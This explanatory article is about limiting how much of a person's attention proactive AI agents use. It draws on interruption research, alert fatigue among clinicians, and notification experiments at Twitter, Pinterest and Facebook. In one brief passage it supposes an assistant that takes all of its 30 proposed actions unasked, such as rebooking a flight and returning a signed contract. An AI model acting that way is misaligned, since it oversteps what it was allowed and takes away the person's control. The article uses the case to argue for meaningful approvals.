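# Budgeting human attention for AI agents that propose actions unasked

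## Agents that propose actions unasked, and the attention they use

A proactive agent is an AI system that starts a conversation or takes an action without being asked. Most software assistants respond only when a person asks a question or gives an order. A proactive agent reads someone's mail, calendar, code or accounts in the background, looks for something useful to do, and then either does it or writes to the person about it. A proposal is a message in which the agent suggests an action the person did not ask for. Every proposal, good or bad, uses some of the person's limited attention. Anyone who builds such an agent must therefore decide which proposals to send, how many, and when, so that the person can still get work done and give real thought to what they approve.

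### Assistants that write first

Consumer products of this kind are recent. In September 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, previewed a feature that did research on its own initiative and delivered updates based on a person's chats, feedback and calendar. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) opened with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." A year later, three large developers released agents that go further, all within about six weeks.

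Meta's *Introducing Muse* came first, in early September 2026. It presents a personal agent that "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas". People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, so its suggestions can appear alongside messages from family and friends. Each person decides how much access the agent gets.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. When nobody is working with a dot, it uses read-only tools to check the apps its owner has connected. Reynar (2026), in a software vendor's blog post titled *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's account of one early tester. His dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. OpenAI gave a second example on 2 December 2026 in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which extended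 Dots to the ChatGPT Plus plan worldwide. A dot may notice that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner agrees.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, opened a research preview of its own "proactive agent" to some paying subscribers on 21 October, according to its *Release notes* (2026). On the product page, *Claude Duet*, Anthropic promises that the agent briefs its user every morning, drafts next steps, and "then goes quiet until something needs you". The promise covers the user's attention as well as their work, but it leaves open the hard part, which is who or what decides what needs the user.

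The investor and blogger Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, thinks this initiative is what separates the new agents from Siri and Alexa. People who can ask a machine for anything often cannot think what to ask for, and an agent's suggestion helps them start. Siegler mostly likes the suggestions he gets. One reminds him to answer a message before the deadline it mentions, and another points him to old emails relevant to a question in a thread. But he expects people to switch off a service that suggests too much.

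### What counts as unasked

The definition at the head of this section is less precise than it sounds. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request", but it is not always clear what counts as explicit. Someone who tells an agent to watch for two-bedroom flats under a certain rent has asked for something, though not for the particular message that arrives during dinner, while someone whose agent spots an increase in the internet bill has asked for nothing at all. It is better to treat the difference as one of degree. A broad instruction given weeks ago gives the agent a subject to write about, but it seldom settles whether a particular message is welcome when it arrives.

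An agent can also be proactive while carrying out a request. Oh and colleagues distinguish agents by what prompts them to look for useful work, which may be an ongoing request from the user, an event in the outside world, or the agent's own periodic review. Suppose a person asks an agent to book a hotel near a conference, and while booking it the agent finds that the conference has moved to another city. If the agent suggests changing the train ticket as well, that suggestion is a proposal, because the person asked only for the hotel.

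Agents also differ in how much they do on their own. In Oh and colleagues' scheme, an agent at the shallowest depth only prepares, gathering or organising material without showing it to anyone. At the next depth it suggests, presenting its work for review. At the deepest it executes, acting without further confirmation. The same person may want different depths for related tasks. For example, a developer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application itself.

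The depth of an agent's action, whether it suggests, prepares or executes, affects when it needs a person's attention. Only suggesting needs attention immediately. Preparing takes no attention until the material appears, and executing happens without asking, though the person may later have to check or undo what the agent did.

An agent can also do and say nothing. Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus*, an essay about assistants for programmers, lists four things an agent can do when it finds something notable: notify the programmer, ask a question, draft the work for later review, or stay silent. The essay treats silence as a deliberate choice. An older assistant, such as a chatbot, has failed if it doesn't answer a question, but a proactive agent that reads a hundred emails and writes to nobody may have judged every one of them correctly.

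An agent can propose an action without interrupting anyone. An interruption is an event that makes a person suspend a task they intend to resume. A suggestion in a morning summary that the person reads before starting work uses attention but doesn't interrupt a task. If the same suggestion arrives as a phone alert while the person is doing their taxes, it also interrupts them.

### Four messages that draw on the same attention

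An agent's proposals compete for attention with three other kinds of message it sends. The sample conversation on the Duet page, in which the agent helps the owner of a small chain of cafés, contains all four kinds.

The agent reports that 23 of 26 documents are ready for investors and names the three that are missing. It offers to fetch two of them, which is a proposal because nobody asked for it. When the owner complains that a slide is too busy, the agent splits its content in two and asks whether the result is better. This is a clarifying question, because the owner wants the work done and the agent needs to know how. The owner then tells the agent to send the slides to an investor, and the agent drafts the email and asks whether to send it in the owner's name. This is an approval request, a message asking the person to allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. The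 last message, a note that the installation of an espresso machine has slipped to 10 November, which is tight but workable, is a progress report and needs no answer.

These types of message differ most clearly when the person does not reply. An ignored proposal leaves things as they were. If a clarifying question is ignored, the agent has to stop or guess. An ignored approval request blocks one action, perhaps at the last step of an hour's work, and an ignored progress report usually does no harm. A designer can therefore delay some messages much more safely than others.

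But the categories overlap. "Proposal" describes where the idea came from, and "approval request" describes what the agent is asking for, so one message can be both. On the Duet page, for example, the agent has filled in a county health-permit form for a new café and shows the $640 fee with buttons to approve or decline payment. The payment request expires in eight minutes. If the owner never mentioned the permit, this message is both a proposal and an approval request, and it needs the owner's attention quickly. The forgotten invoice and the discounted television are similar examples.

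The person receiving a message may not be able to tell which category it belongs to. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes*, which cover a version of Claude that operates a web browser, describe a notification that comes either when the agent needs permission or when it has finished a task. The person has to look to find out which, and looking takes some attention, so a limit that counts only proposals can miss much of the attention an agent uses. An agent could stay well within a limit of five proposals a day and still send forty questions and reports.

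### Attention as a scarce resource

In 1971, when the worry was computer printouts, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Counting only the money spent to produce and send a message therefore leaves out the reader's attention, which Simon suggested measuring by the time the reader spends. One more suggestion from an AI agent costs its developer almost nothing, but the reader still has to spend time on it.

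Simon also said that a new information system reduces the demand on people's attention only if it absorbs more of the information they used to receive than it produces. An agent that reads a person's mail can meet this condition if it passes on what matters and the person stops opening most of the mail, even though the agent adds a handful of proposals. If the person still reads every email, perhaps because they do not yet trust the agent, the proposals only add to what they have to read.

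An attention budget limits how much of a person's attention an agent may use in a given period or task. The limit can take three forms. The simplest is a number of messages, such as six a day. This is easy to enforce and explain, but it treats all messages alike. In the Duet example of the café owner's morning, the $640 permit fee, which needs a glance and a tap, counts the same as a customer's changes to a $410,000 contract renewal, which need careful reading. A limit on number also rewards an agent for packing several matters into one long message.

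A limit on time, say fifteen minutes a day, deals with that, but it counts a minute at lunch the same as a minute in the middle of a difficult calculation. A limit on total burden is the most complete. It adds the errors and stress a message causes to the time it takes, and expresses the sum in a single unit such as minutes or money. Ideally, designers would limit this total, but it is the hardest to measure, because the agent must estimate what the person is doing and how much harm an interruption would do, and somebody must decide how many minutes an error is worth. A practical system may well enforce a number and use estimates of the burden to choose it.

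### Thirty possible proposals in one day

In an invented example that later sections return to, an assistant reads one person's mail and calendar during a working day from 8:00 to 18:00 and finds 30 actions it could propose. Twenty are minor, such as unsubscribing from a newsletter, filing a receipt, or adding a colleague's birthday to the calendar. Eight are moderately useful, such as drafting a reply to a supplier or moving one of two meetings that overlap next week. The other two are time-critical. At 11:10 an airline cancels the person's evening flight and holds a seat on another flight until noon. At 15:30 a client writes that a contract due tomorrow must instead be signed and returned by 17:00 today.

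Suppose the assistant sends all 30 proposals as they arise, one every twenty minutes on average. If each takes one minute to read and answer, and returning to the interrupted work takes no time, the person spends half an hour on proposals, including twenty minutes on newsletters, receipts and the like. Many people would accept that. A bigger problem is that the two time-critical proposals look like the other 28. If a busy person opens only ten of the 30 at random, the chance of opening both time-critical proposals is (10/30) × (9/29), or about 10%, and the chance of opening neither is (20/30) × (19/29), or about 44%. Real readers do better because they see subject lines and know that airlines matter on travel days, but this sorting takes attention, and they might have hoped the assistant would do it for them. If Siegler is right about annoyance, some of them will also turn the assistant off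 and receive no proposals at all.

Sending nothing uses no attention, and that may be right for the 20 minor proposals. But the person also loses the seat, and probably misses the contract deadline, unless they happen to check their mail in time. They lose the eight moderately useful proposals too, which matter little individually but together might have saved a good part of an afternoon. And if the assistant never sends anything, the person cannot tell a day when nothing happened from a day when the assistant missed something, so they have to keep reading everything.

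If the assistant had these labels in advance, it should send the two urgent proposals at once, hold the eight for a quiet moment, and drop most of the 20. But the labels come from the person's own judgement at the end of the day. At 11:10 the assistant has an email from an airline, and airlines also send advertisements for cheap flights. It must estimate how much the matter is worth, how long it can wait, and what the person is doing.

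Designers have four main controls for this. They can test each message before it goes out, for example with the rule in An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* that an agent should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. They can limit the number of messages, regardless of the merits of each. They can hold proposals back and group them, so that eight suggestions cause one interruption. And they can assign levels of urgency, so that the phone rings for the cancelled flight but not for the newsletter. An assistant that carried out all 30 actions without asking would rebook a flight and return a signed contract that nobody had agreed to, though it would be simpler and use hardly any attention. People keep control of such an agent largely by allowing some actions and refusing others, which takes the same attention that proposals use up. If they approve the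 thirtieth request of the day without reading it, they have little control over what the agent does.

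## What a single interruption costs

In the invented example, thirty proposals took only half an hour because the person went back to work immediately after answering each one. Real people take longer to get back to work, and the effect researchers find depends on whether they measure time, mistakes or stress.

### From the alert back to the task

Suppose the person is copying figures from invoices into a spreadsheet and has reached row 14 when, at 11:10, their phone buzzes with the assistant's report of the cancelled flight. They carry on for a few seconds to finish the row or at least note where they are. Psychologists call this gap between the alert and the switch the interruption lag. The person then turns to the interrupting task, reading the proposal and deciding about the new flight. When they put the phone down and look at the spreadsheet again, the delay before they type the next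 figure is the resumption lag. They may also make an error later, such as skipping row 15 or entering row 14 twice, and not notice until the totals fail to match.

In 2002, the psychologists Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton proposed an influential explanation called memory for goals. A goal in this theory can be as small as the intention to enter row 15 next. Each goal has a level of activation in memory, and the most active goal controls what the person does. To deal with the flight, the person has to strengthen that new goal until it is the most active, and meanwhile the spreadsheet goal fades. By the time they return, it may be too weak to guide them again without a cue, meaning something they associate with it, such as the cursor in an empty cell. The theory gives people a reason to spend the few seconds of the interruption lag fixing the spreadsheet goal in mind and linking it to a cue.

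Office workers seem to prepare this way. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. After an alert appeared but before they switched to it, people finished paragraphs at a much higher rate than usual, perhaps to reach a stopping place. They also returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to windows that other programs had covered. The visible windows may have served as cues, although people may also leave in view the work they most intend to resume.

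### A few seconds are enough to cause mistakes

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) tested how short an interruption could be and still do harm. They taught 300 students a seven-step procedure whose order spelled the word UNRAVEL. At each step, students made one choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for example, they decided whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether it was red or yellow. After L they started again at U. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. About every six steps, a box appeared and students had to type a few characters into it before carrying on.

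The longer interruptions required students to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. On the first response afterwards, students performed the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on the responses that followed. The shorter interruptions required two characters, took 2.8 seconds, and raised the error rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. That is about one extra mistake for every 25 longer interruptions and one for every 43 shorter ones. Students lost their place, but once they had picked a step they carried it out as accurately as before, and by the second response they were back to normal. The longer interruptions delayed the next correct response by about 0.3 seconds, and the shorter ones caused no measurable delay.

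Fading memory alone cannot explain this result, because a 2.8-second interruption lasted no longer than one ordinary step of the task. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to something keeps related memories active, and that turning to something else, even briefly, removes that support.

Earlier experiments had usually found the opposite pattern, with long delays and no extra errors. Many of them used richer displays that let people work out where they had been. The UNRAVEL students had no such help, and the experimenters told anyone who scored above 90% to go faster. It seems that people can either take time after an interruption to check where they were, or skip the check and make more mistakes.

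Interruptions can also make work take more effort. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a personnel manager who comes back from holiday to a full inbox. Each person answered three batches of twelve emails, one of them without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question they had to answer at once. The questions concerned personnel in one of these batches and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

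People finished the interrupted batches faster, not counting the time they spent on the supervisor's questions. They took 22.8 minutes for the undisturbed batch and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes for the interrupted ones, with no significant difference in errors or politeness. Their replies were a word or two shorter. But they rated their stress at more than 9 on a scale from 1 to 20, up from 6.9, and also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time to interruptions work faster to make up for it.

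These results do not show that interrupting people saves time. The measured times exclude the interruptions themselves, and each interrupted batch lasted only about 20 minutes, so people may not be able to keep up that pace all day. The errors were slips such as typos and misspelled names, which are weak evidence of the quality of anyone's judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes a George Mason University study in which interruptions made people's work worse overall.

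### Where the 23 minutes come from

Articles about productivity often quote a much larger figure. A UC Irvine notice about a *Forbes* article that cites Gloria Mark, a researcher at the university, repeats the usual claim that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" after an interruption. The number comes from Mark's research, but she did not measure how long people take to regain focus.

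Mark told Gallup that her team followed 36 office workers for three days and timed everything they did to the second. The workers resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and worked on about two other tasks in between. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports a similar average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds for 24 workers at a company that provided technology and accounting services to bond managers. Those workers turned to an average of 2.26 other pieces of work first. Both times are quoted, and Capuano, who interviewed Mark for the University of California, uses the 25 minutes.

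Both figures therefore measure how long people stayed away from a piece of work, including the interruption itself and whatever else they did before coming back, not how long they took to regain concentration after returning. The figures also include times when people interrupted themselves. In the 2005 study, these made up 52% of interruptions and kept people away for 29 minutes, compared with under 23 minutes for interruptions by somebody or something else.

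The average is also a poor guide to a typical case. The standard deviation in the 2005 study was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the mean, which suggests many short absences and a few very long ones. For example, nine absences of eight minutes and one of three hours would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation as the study found.

Iqbal and Horvitz divide the time people spend away from a task after an alert into two stages. After an email alert, people took about nine and a half minutes on average to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had responded to the alert at once then took another sixteen and a half minutes to resume what they had been doing. For instant messages, the two stages lasted about eight and eleven minutes. People spent part of the first stage on other mail, opening messages at about seven times their usual rate. After 27% of alerts, they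 took more than two hours to return to the window they had just been using.

These logs cannot show what the same people would have done without the alert. Iqbal and Horvitz attributed a switch to the alert if it came within 15 seconds. But everyone they interviewed also checked mail out of habit, so some of the time would have been lost even without alerts.

The 23-minute figure can't sensibly be applied to every message, because thirty proposals would then take the person in the invented example more than eleven and a half hours of a ten-hour day. Multiplying the UNRAVEL results by thirty gives about nine seconds of delay and one extra mistake, plus the time spent answering. Most office work probably falls somewhere between these estimates, and much depends on whether the person answers one message and goes back to work or stays to clear the inbox. A designer can reduce the chances of distraction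 by letting the person accept or decline a proposal without opening their mail.

### Asking people to name a price

To compare the cost of an interruption with the value of a proposal, an agent needs both in the same unit. In 2003 Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, used dollars. They filmed people at work over the shoulder while software logged their computer activity, calendar, gaze and conversation. Afterwards each person watched the film and marked every stretch of time as having a low, medium or high cost of interruption. They could also state how much they would pay, at each level, to avoid a phone call or a particular kind of alert. From the logs and labels, a program learned to estimate the probability of each level at any moment. The expected cost of an interruption is then

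expected cost = p(low) × c(low) + p(medium) × c(medium) + p(high) × c(high)

where p is the estimated probability of a level and c is the price the person gave for it. Suppose someone would pay nothing to avoid an alert at a low-cost moment, $1 at a medium one and $4 at a high one. If the program puts the probabilities at 10%, 30% and 60%, the expected cost of an alert is $0 + $0.30 + $2.40, or $2.70.

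Horvitz and Apacible report results for two people, with five hours of recordings from each. The program identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that person's most common level. The gain is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and picked the test slices at random. The first person's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, so almost every test slice came from a stretch that the program had already trained on.

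When the researchers tested each person's model on the other person, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than the constant guess. A model trained on three people together did better, at 55% and 66%. Models that used only computer activity reached 64% and 60%, while those that used only the calendar reached 53% and 44%, which for the first person was no better than guessing. An assistant that sees only someone's mail and calendar may therefore have little information about whether this is a good moment to bring up a task, even if it has plenty about the task itself.

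A year later, *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible) replaced the filming with a pop-up that asked people from time to time whether they were busy. After several weeks, the models for four people were right 70%, 71%, 85% and 87% of the time. These figures mean little without knowing how often each person was busy, since a program that always answers "busy" is right 85% of the time about someone who is busy 85% of the time. BusyBody predicts only whether a person is busy, and the person then sets the dollar cost of an interruption in each state. One participant set it at a dollar when busy and nothing when free, so their expected cost in dollars equaled the probability that they were busy.

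In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) used pop-ups to ask 44 people how busy they were, and treated each question as an interruption with its own cost. The researchers themselves set that cost at $2 for a busy person and $1 for anyone else. Two of the four versions they tested asked only when the expected improvement in the model outweighed the cost. Participants found the pop-ups somewhat annoying.

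Prices that people state themselves have weaknesses too. Nobody in these studies had to pay, and a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Iqbal and Horvitz found that workers spent more time on alerts and their aftermath than they realised, so the prices people name are probably too low. A price for one alert also doesn't reflect how many came before it, although people respond less as alerts pile up. An agent can still use rough prices to choose the better of two moments, because it only needs to know which has the lower price, but to decide whether a $20 saving justifies an interruption at all, it needs a price that is about right.

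### Interruptions people welcome

Some interruptions help. Workers in the 2005 study told Mark and colleagues that interruptions about their current task were useful, and one manager called these "interactions" and the others "disruptions". The 2008 experiment found no such advantage, as questions about personnel were as disruptive as questions about hot dogs. But the supervisor in that experiment asked for information and never offered any. A colleague who mentions that one of the invoices is a duplicate also breaks the person's concentration but saves them from a mistake, and an agent's proposal could do the same.

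An interruption can improve performance on the task it interrupts. Altmann and colleagues cite experiments in which interruptions reduced errors by changing how alert people were, changing how they approached the work, or breaking up a long, monotonous task on which their attention would otherwise have slipped. Office workers in Iqbal and Horvitz's study preferred to choose when to switch tasks, but they kept their alerts on because they wanted to know what had come in.

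### From these experiments to an agent's proposal

None of these studies involved an AI agent, and some of the differences suggest that a proposal would disrupt work less than the interruptions they measured. The students had to respond at once, whereas a person can leave a proposal until a natural break in their work. Some of the Microsoft employees answered instant messages quickly because they felt somebody was waiting, and people may feel less obliged to an agent. A spreadsheet also shows where its user stopped, which the UNRAVEL screen did not.

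Unlike typing two letters, however, deciding whether to accept a proposal to rebook a flight requires judgement. The person has to think about times, prices and the meeting at the other end, and perhaps look something up. That takes longer and gives them more opportunities to drift into other work. For proposals of this kind, the office studies are probably the better guide to how long people stay away, even though they are about twenty years old and cannot separate the effect of an alert from that of habit.

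A proposal can also interrupt someone who is still considering an earlier one. It is mildly reassuring that in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, people who broke off in the middle of a decision made choices that were no worse overall. The hurried work in the 2008 experiment is more worrying, because someone who answers routine emails faster to make up for interruptions may also approve a payment faster. A count of misspelled names would not show whether they had read the amount.

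## How repeated notifications lose their effect

A person copying invoices into a spreadsheet will probably look at their phone the first time it buzzes, but they may ignore the thirtieth buzz of the day. People respond less to alerts as they become frequent or often irrelevant, which researchers call alert fatigue. A useless message therefore takes time and also makes the person less likely to read the next one. Experiments on single interruptions don't measure this second effect.

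### Three reasons people stop responding

The simplest reason is habituation: people respond less to a stimulus the more it repeats. If habituation explains alert fatigue, people should respond most when an alert is new and less as the weeks go by, even if every alert is correct. The remedy would be to retire old alerts or change how they look. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a similar approach, a system that favours variety in the notifications each person gets. Engagement rose, but Instagram also sent fewer notifications, so variety may not explain all of the increase.

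People can also learn to distrust alerts. After enough false alarms they respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Distrust depends on the share of alerts that are wrong, not on how many there are. People will still leave the building for a smoke detector that has gone off ten times, each time for a real fire. If cooking regularly sets off a detector, changing its sound won't restore their trust. The remedy is to make the alerts more accurate or to help people check them.

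People may get more alerts than they can read, even if they trust the alerts and have not tired of them. If overload is the cause, response rates should fall when several alerts arrive together or the work is difficult, and return to normal once the load eases. Sending fewer alerts, or waiting for a quieter moment to send them, should help.

These causes are hard to separate. A false alarm takes time to read, so it adds to overload as well as distrust. People who have stopped responding also may not know why.

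### Drug warnings that clinicians override

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a patient is allergic to a drug or that the drug interacts with another medicine. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a review in which override rates ranged from 49% to 96%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff saw 850,672 medication alerts in 2023 and overrode 98% of them. Many overrides are sensible, because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, and clinicians may then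 miss the rare alert that matters.

Ancker and colleagues tested possible reasons that clinicians ignore alerts, using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted about 19% of them. That clinician also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

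Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder, so workload did not seem to matter. But clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. About a quarter of the reminders repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year, and each rise of five percentage points in that share went with a 10% drop in acceptance.

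The 30% drop in acceptance is large enough that an extra reminder may reduce the total number accepted. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Raising that to 4.2 while acceptance falls to 70% of its old rate gives (4.2 × 0.7) / 3.2 = 0.92, or about 8% fewer accepted reminders. The margin of error runs from 21% fewer to 8% more. The study also compared different clinicians without changing how many reminders anyone received, so those with more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

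Ancker and colleagues found little sign of habituation when they followed clinicians' responses to six new reminders for at least six months each. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one, the flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are not many, and clinicians who already received thousands a year may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. An earlier randomised study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

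Alerts can keep their effect even as they become more frequent. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. These alerts grew from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, yet clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of them every year. Few doctors would know a patient's genetic results from memory, so the alert usually gives them new information.

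Override rates can exaggerate how well removing irrelevant alerts works. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired such alerts. Suppose the hospital had removed half of its alerts, all of which pharmacists had been overriding. Of every 100 original alerts, 50 would remain, and pharmacists would accept the same seven as before. Their override rate would be 43 out of 50, or 86%, even if they paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. Pharmacists would still benefit, because they would no longer have to dismiss the other 50.

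### Responding as often as the alarm is right

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of distrust because researchers control how often the alarm is wrong. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly three-quarters of the alarms when three-quarters were genuine. The other 10% answered all or none.

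Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are genuine, is a poor strategy when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are genuine, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). In the invented example, ten of the thirty proposals are worth reading, so a person who matches will open about ten. If they choose at random, their chance of opening both urgent proposals is the same 10% as before.

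People are less likely to ignore alarms when they can check them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 people who did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also working on something else. When at most half of the alarms were genuine and people could not check them, most participants ignored a substantial number. When they could compare an alarm with the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. The result depended on workload and changed when the researchers added another task.

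Outside the laboratory, the link between false alarms and distrust is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that false collision warnings usually make drivers comply less, but that some experiments found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of studies of wearable monitors, describes hospital staff who ignored frequent false alarms and sometimes disabled them. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on their system's poor alerts and so felt no fatigue from them. A survey that measured only fatigue would therefore not show that staff had given up on the alerts.

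### A day without notifications

In *An in situ study of mobile phone notifications* (2014), participants received an average of 63.5 notifications a day, mostly from messaging apps and email, and usually looked at them within minutes, even with the phone on silent. Participants who received more notifications reported more negative emotions, but those who received more messages and social updates also felt more connected to others.

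Pielot and Rello (2016), in *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, asked 30 volunteers to turn off notifications on all their devices for 24 hours and compared that day with an ordinary one. They had planned a full week, but too many people refused. Without notifications, the volunteers felt less distracted (from 2.6 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5) and more productive (3.4 to 3.9). But they also worried more about missing something (1.8 to 2.9) and felt less connected to friends (3.9 to 3.1). Their stress did not change, and many checked their phones more often to make up for the missing alerts.

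The effects were measured over one day and based on people's own ratings, but 22 of the 30 volunteers planned to silence some or all of their notifications in future, and two years later 13 of them had fully done so (Pielot and Rello, 2017). Much of the worry came from friends and bosses who expected quick replies. People who silence an agent may have less of that worry, but they may still wonder what it has found and keep opening the app to check.

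### What platforms found when they sent fewer

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a study of Twitter, explains why apps have an incentive to send too many notifications. A person can only open a notification that was sent, so each one adds some chance of an open, however small. A system that maximises immediate opens will therefore always send, because it ignores the risk that the person may later start ignoring notifications or turn them off.

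O'Brien and colleagues built a system that counted future opens as well. In Twitter's records, people who had ignored several notifications in a row were less likely than usual to open the next. The notifications may not have caused all of this pattern, since someone who opens them only at weekends will ignore a run of them every week. The researchers therefore tried several assumptions about how much of the pattern the notifications had caused. For 33 days they compared the resulting versions with Twitter's existing rule, which sent a notification only if the predicted chance of an open was high enough.

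The best version of Twitter's rule sent 5.8% fewer notifications, and people opened an 8.0% larger share of them. Daily users rose by 0.2%. When Twitter dropped the rule and sent everything up to a daily limit, it sent 16.8% more notifications, but the open rate fell by 12.0%, so total opens rose by only about 3%. Even so, daily users, one of the measures Twitter cared about most, were up 0.4% after a month, twice the gain from the best version. Versions that cut notifications by about 13% lost between 0.2% and 0.3% of daily users.

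Pinterest reported larger gains. In the talk *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, the engineer Bo Zhao describes a system that gives each user a weekly budget of notifications and sends them where a model predicts the most additional activity. Yan's *Push Notifications* summarises the paper that Zhao and colleagues presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2018. Pinterest sent 6% to 24% fewer notifications, while click rates rose by 11% to 31% and measures of site activity by 1% to 3%. The most active users received fewer emails with no significant loss of activity, and some less active users received more.

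LinkedIn presented its own system at the same conference. According to Yan, the system always delivered messages and connection requests, but sent news about a member's contacts only if it predicted that the member would respond. In *Near Real-time Optimization of Activity-based Notifications*, Tao, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on tens of millions of members and judged it effective. Instagram later chose recipients by how much a notification would increase their activity rather than how likely they were to click. Meta (2022) says this let Instagram send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

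*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, lasting more than a year, in which Facebook filtered out less relevant notifications for some users. At first these users spent less time on Facebook than others did, but after a year they spent more. If Facebook had stopped the experiment early, it would have concluded that the filter was a mistake.

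Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that short and long experiments usually find effects in the same direction. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Effects more often shrink. When Pinterest added badges, marks that tell people something is new, daily users rose by 7% at first but only 2.5% in the long run. However, the experts listed changes to quality or relevance among the cases where short and long experiments can find opposite effects, and Facebook's filter was such a change. Netflix's two-month tests might also be too short to reveal a reversal like the one Facebook took up to a year to see.

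Choosing whom to message and when can reduce unsubscriptions without reducing the number of messages. In *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025), an AI agent made these choices for a financial service. Its messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions than a similar number sent by fixed rules, and the gap widened over eight weeks.

### Why clicks mislead and the harm comes late

One problem with clicks is that the person might have visited anyway. Pinterest's first attempt to allow for this, as Zhao explains it, scored each notification by the formula

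value = (1 − probability of visiting anyway) × probability of clicking

Suppose one user visits on 90% of days without prompting and clicks 40% of notifications, while another visits on 30% of days and clicks 10%. The first clicks four times as often, but the formula gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the first and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the second. By this measure, Pinterest gains more from notifying the second user. The formula wrongly treats visits and clicks as independent, and Zhao found that it scored very active users too low. Pinterest replaced it with a model that predicts how active each person would be at different numbers of notifications per week.

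A click is weak evidence that the person was glad of the message, since they may have opened it out of curiosity and regretted it. An agent's acceptance rate has similar weaknesses, because people accept proposals for things they were about to do anyway, and sometimes accept without reading. A refusal doesn't always mean the proposal was unwelcome, since a person may decline a new flight and still be glad that the agent mentioned it.

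Annoyance can build for weeks without showing up in the records. Once a person mutes or deletes the app, there are no more clicks or refusals to count. The people who remain are more tolerant, so the average click rate may even improve. Muting is also rare enough to be hard to detect in short experiments. In the Twitter experiment, sending more notifications had no clear effect on how many people kept them on, and O'Brien and colleagues note that few people change that setting in any period.

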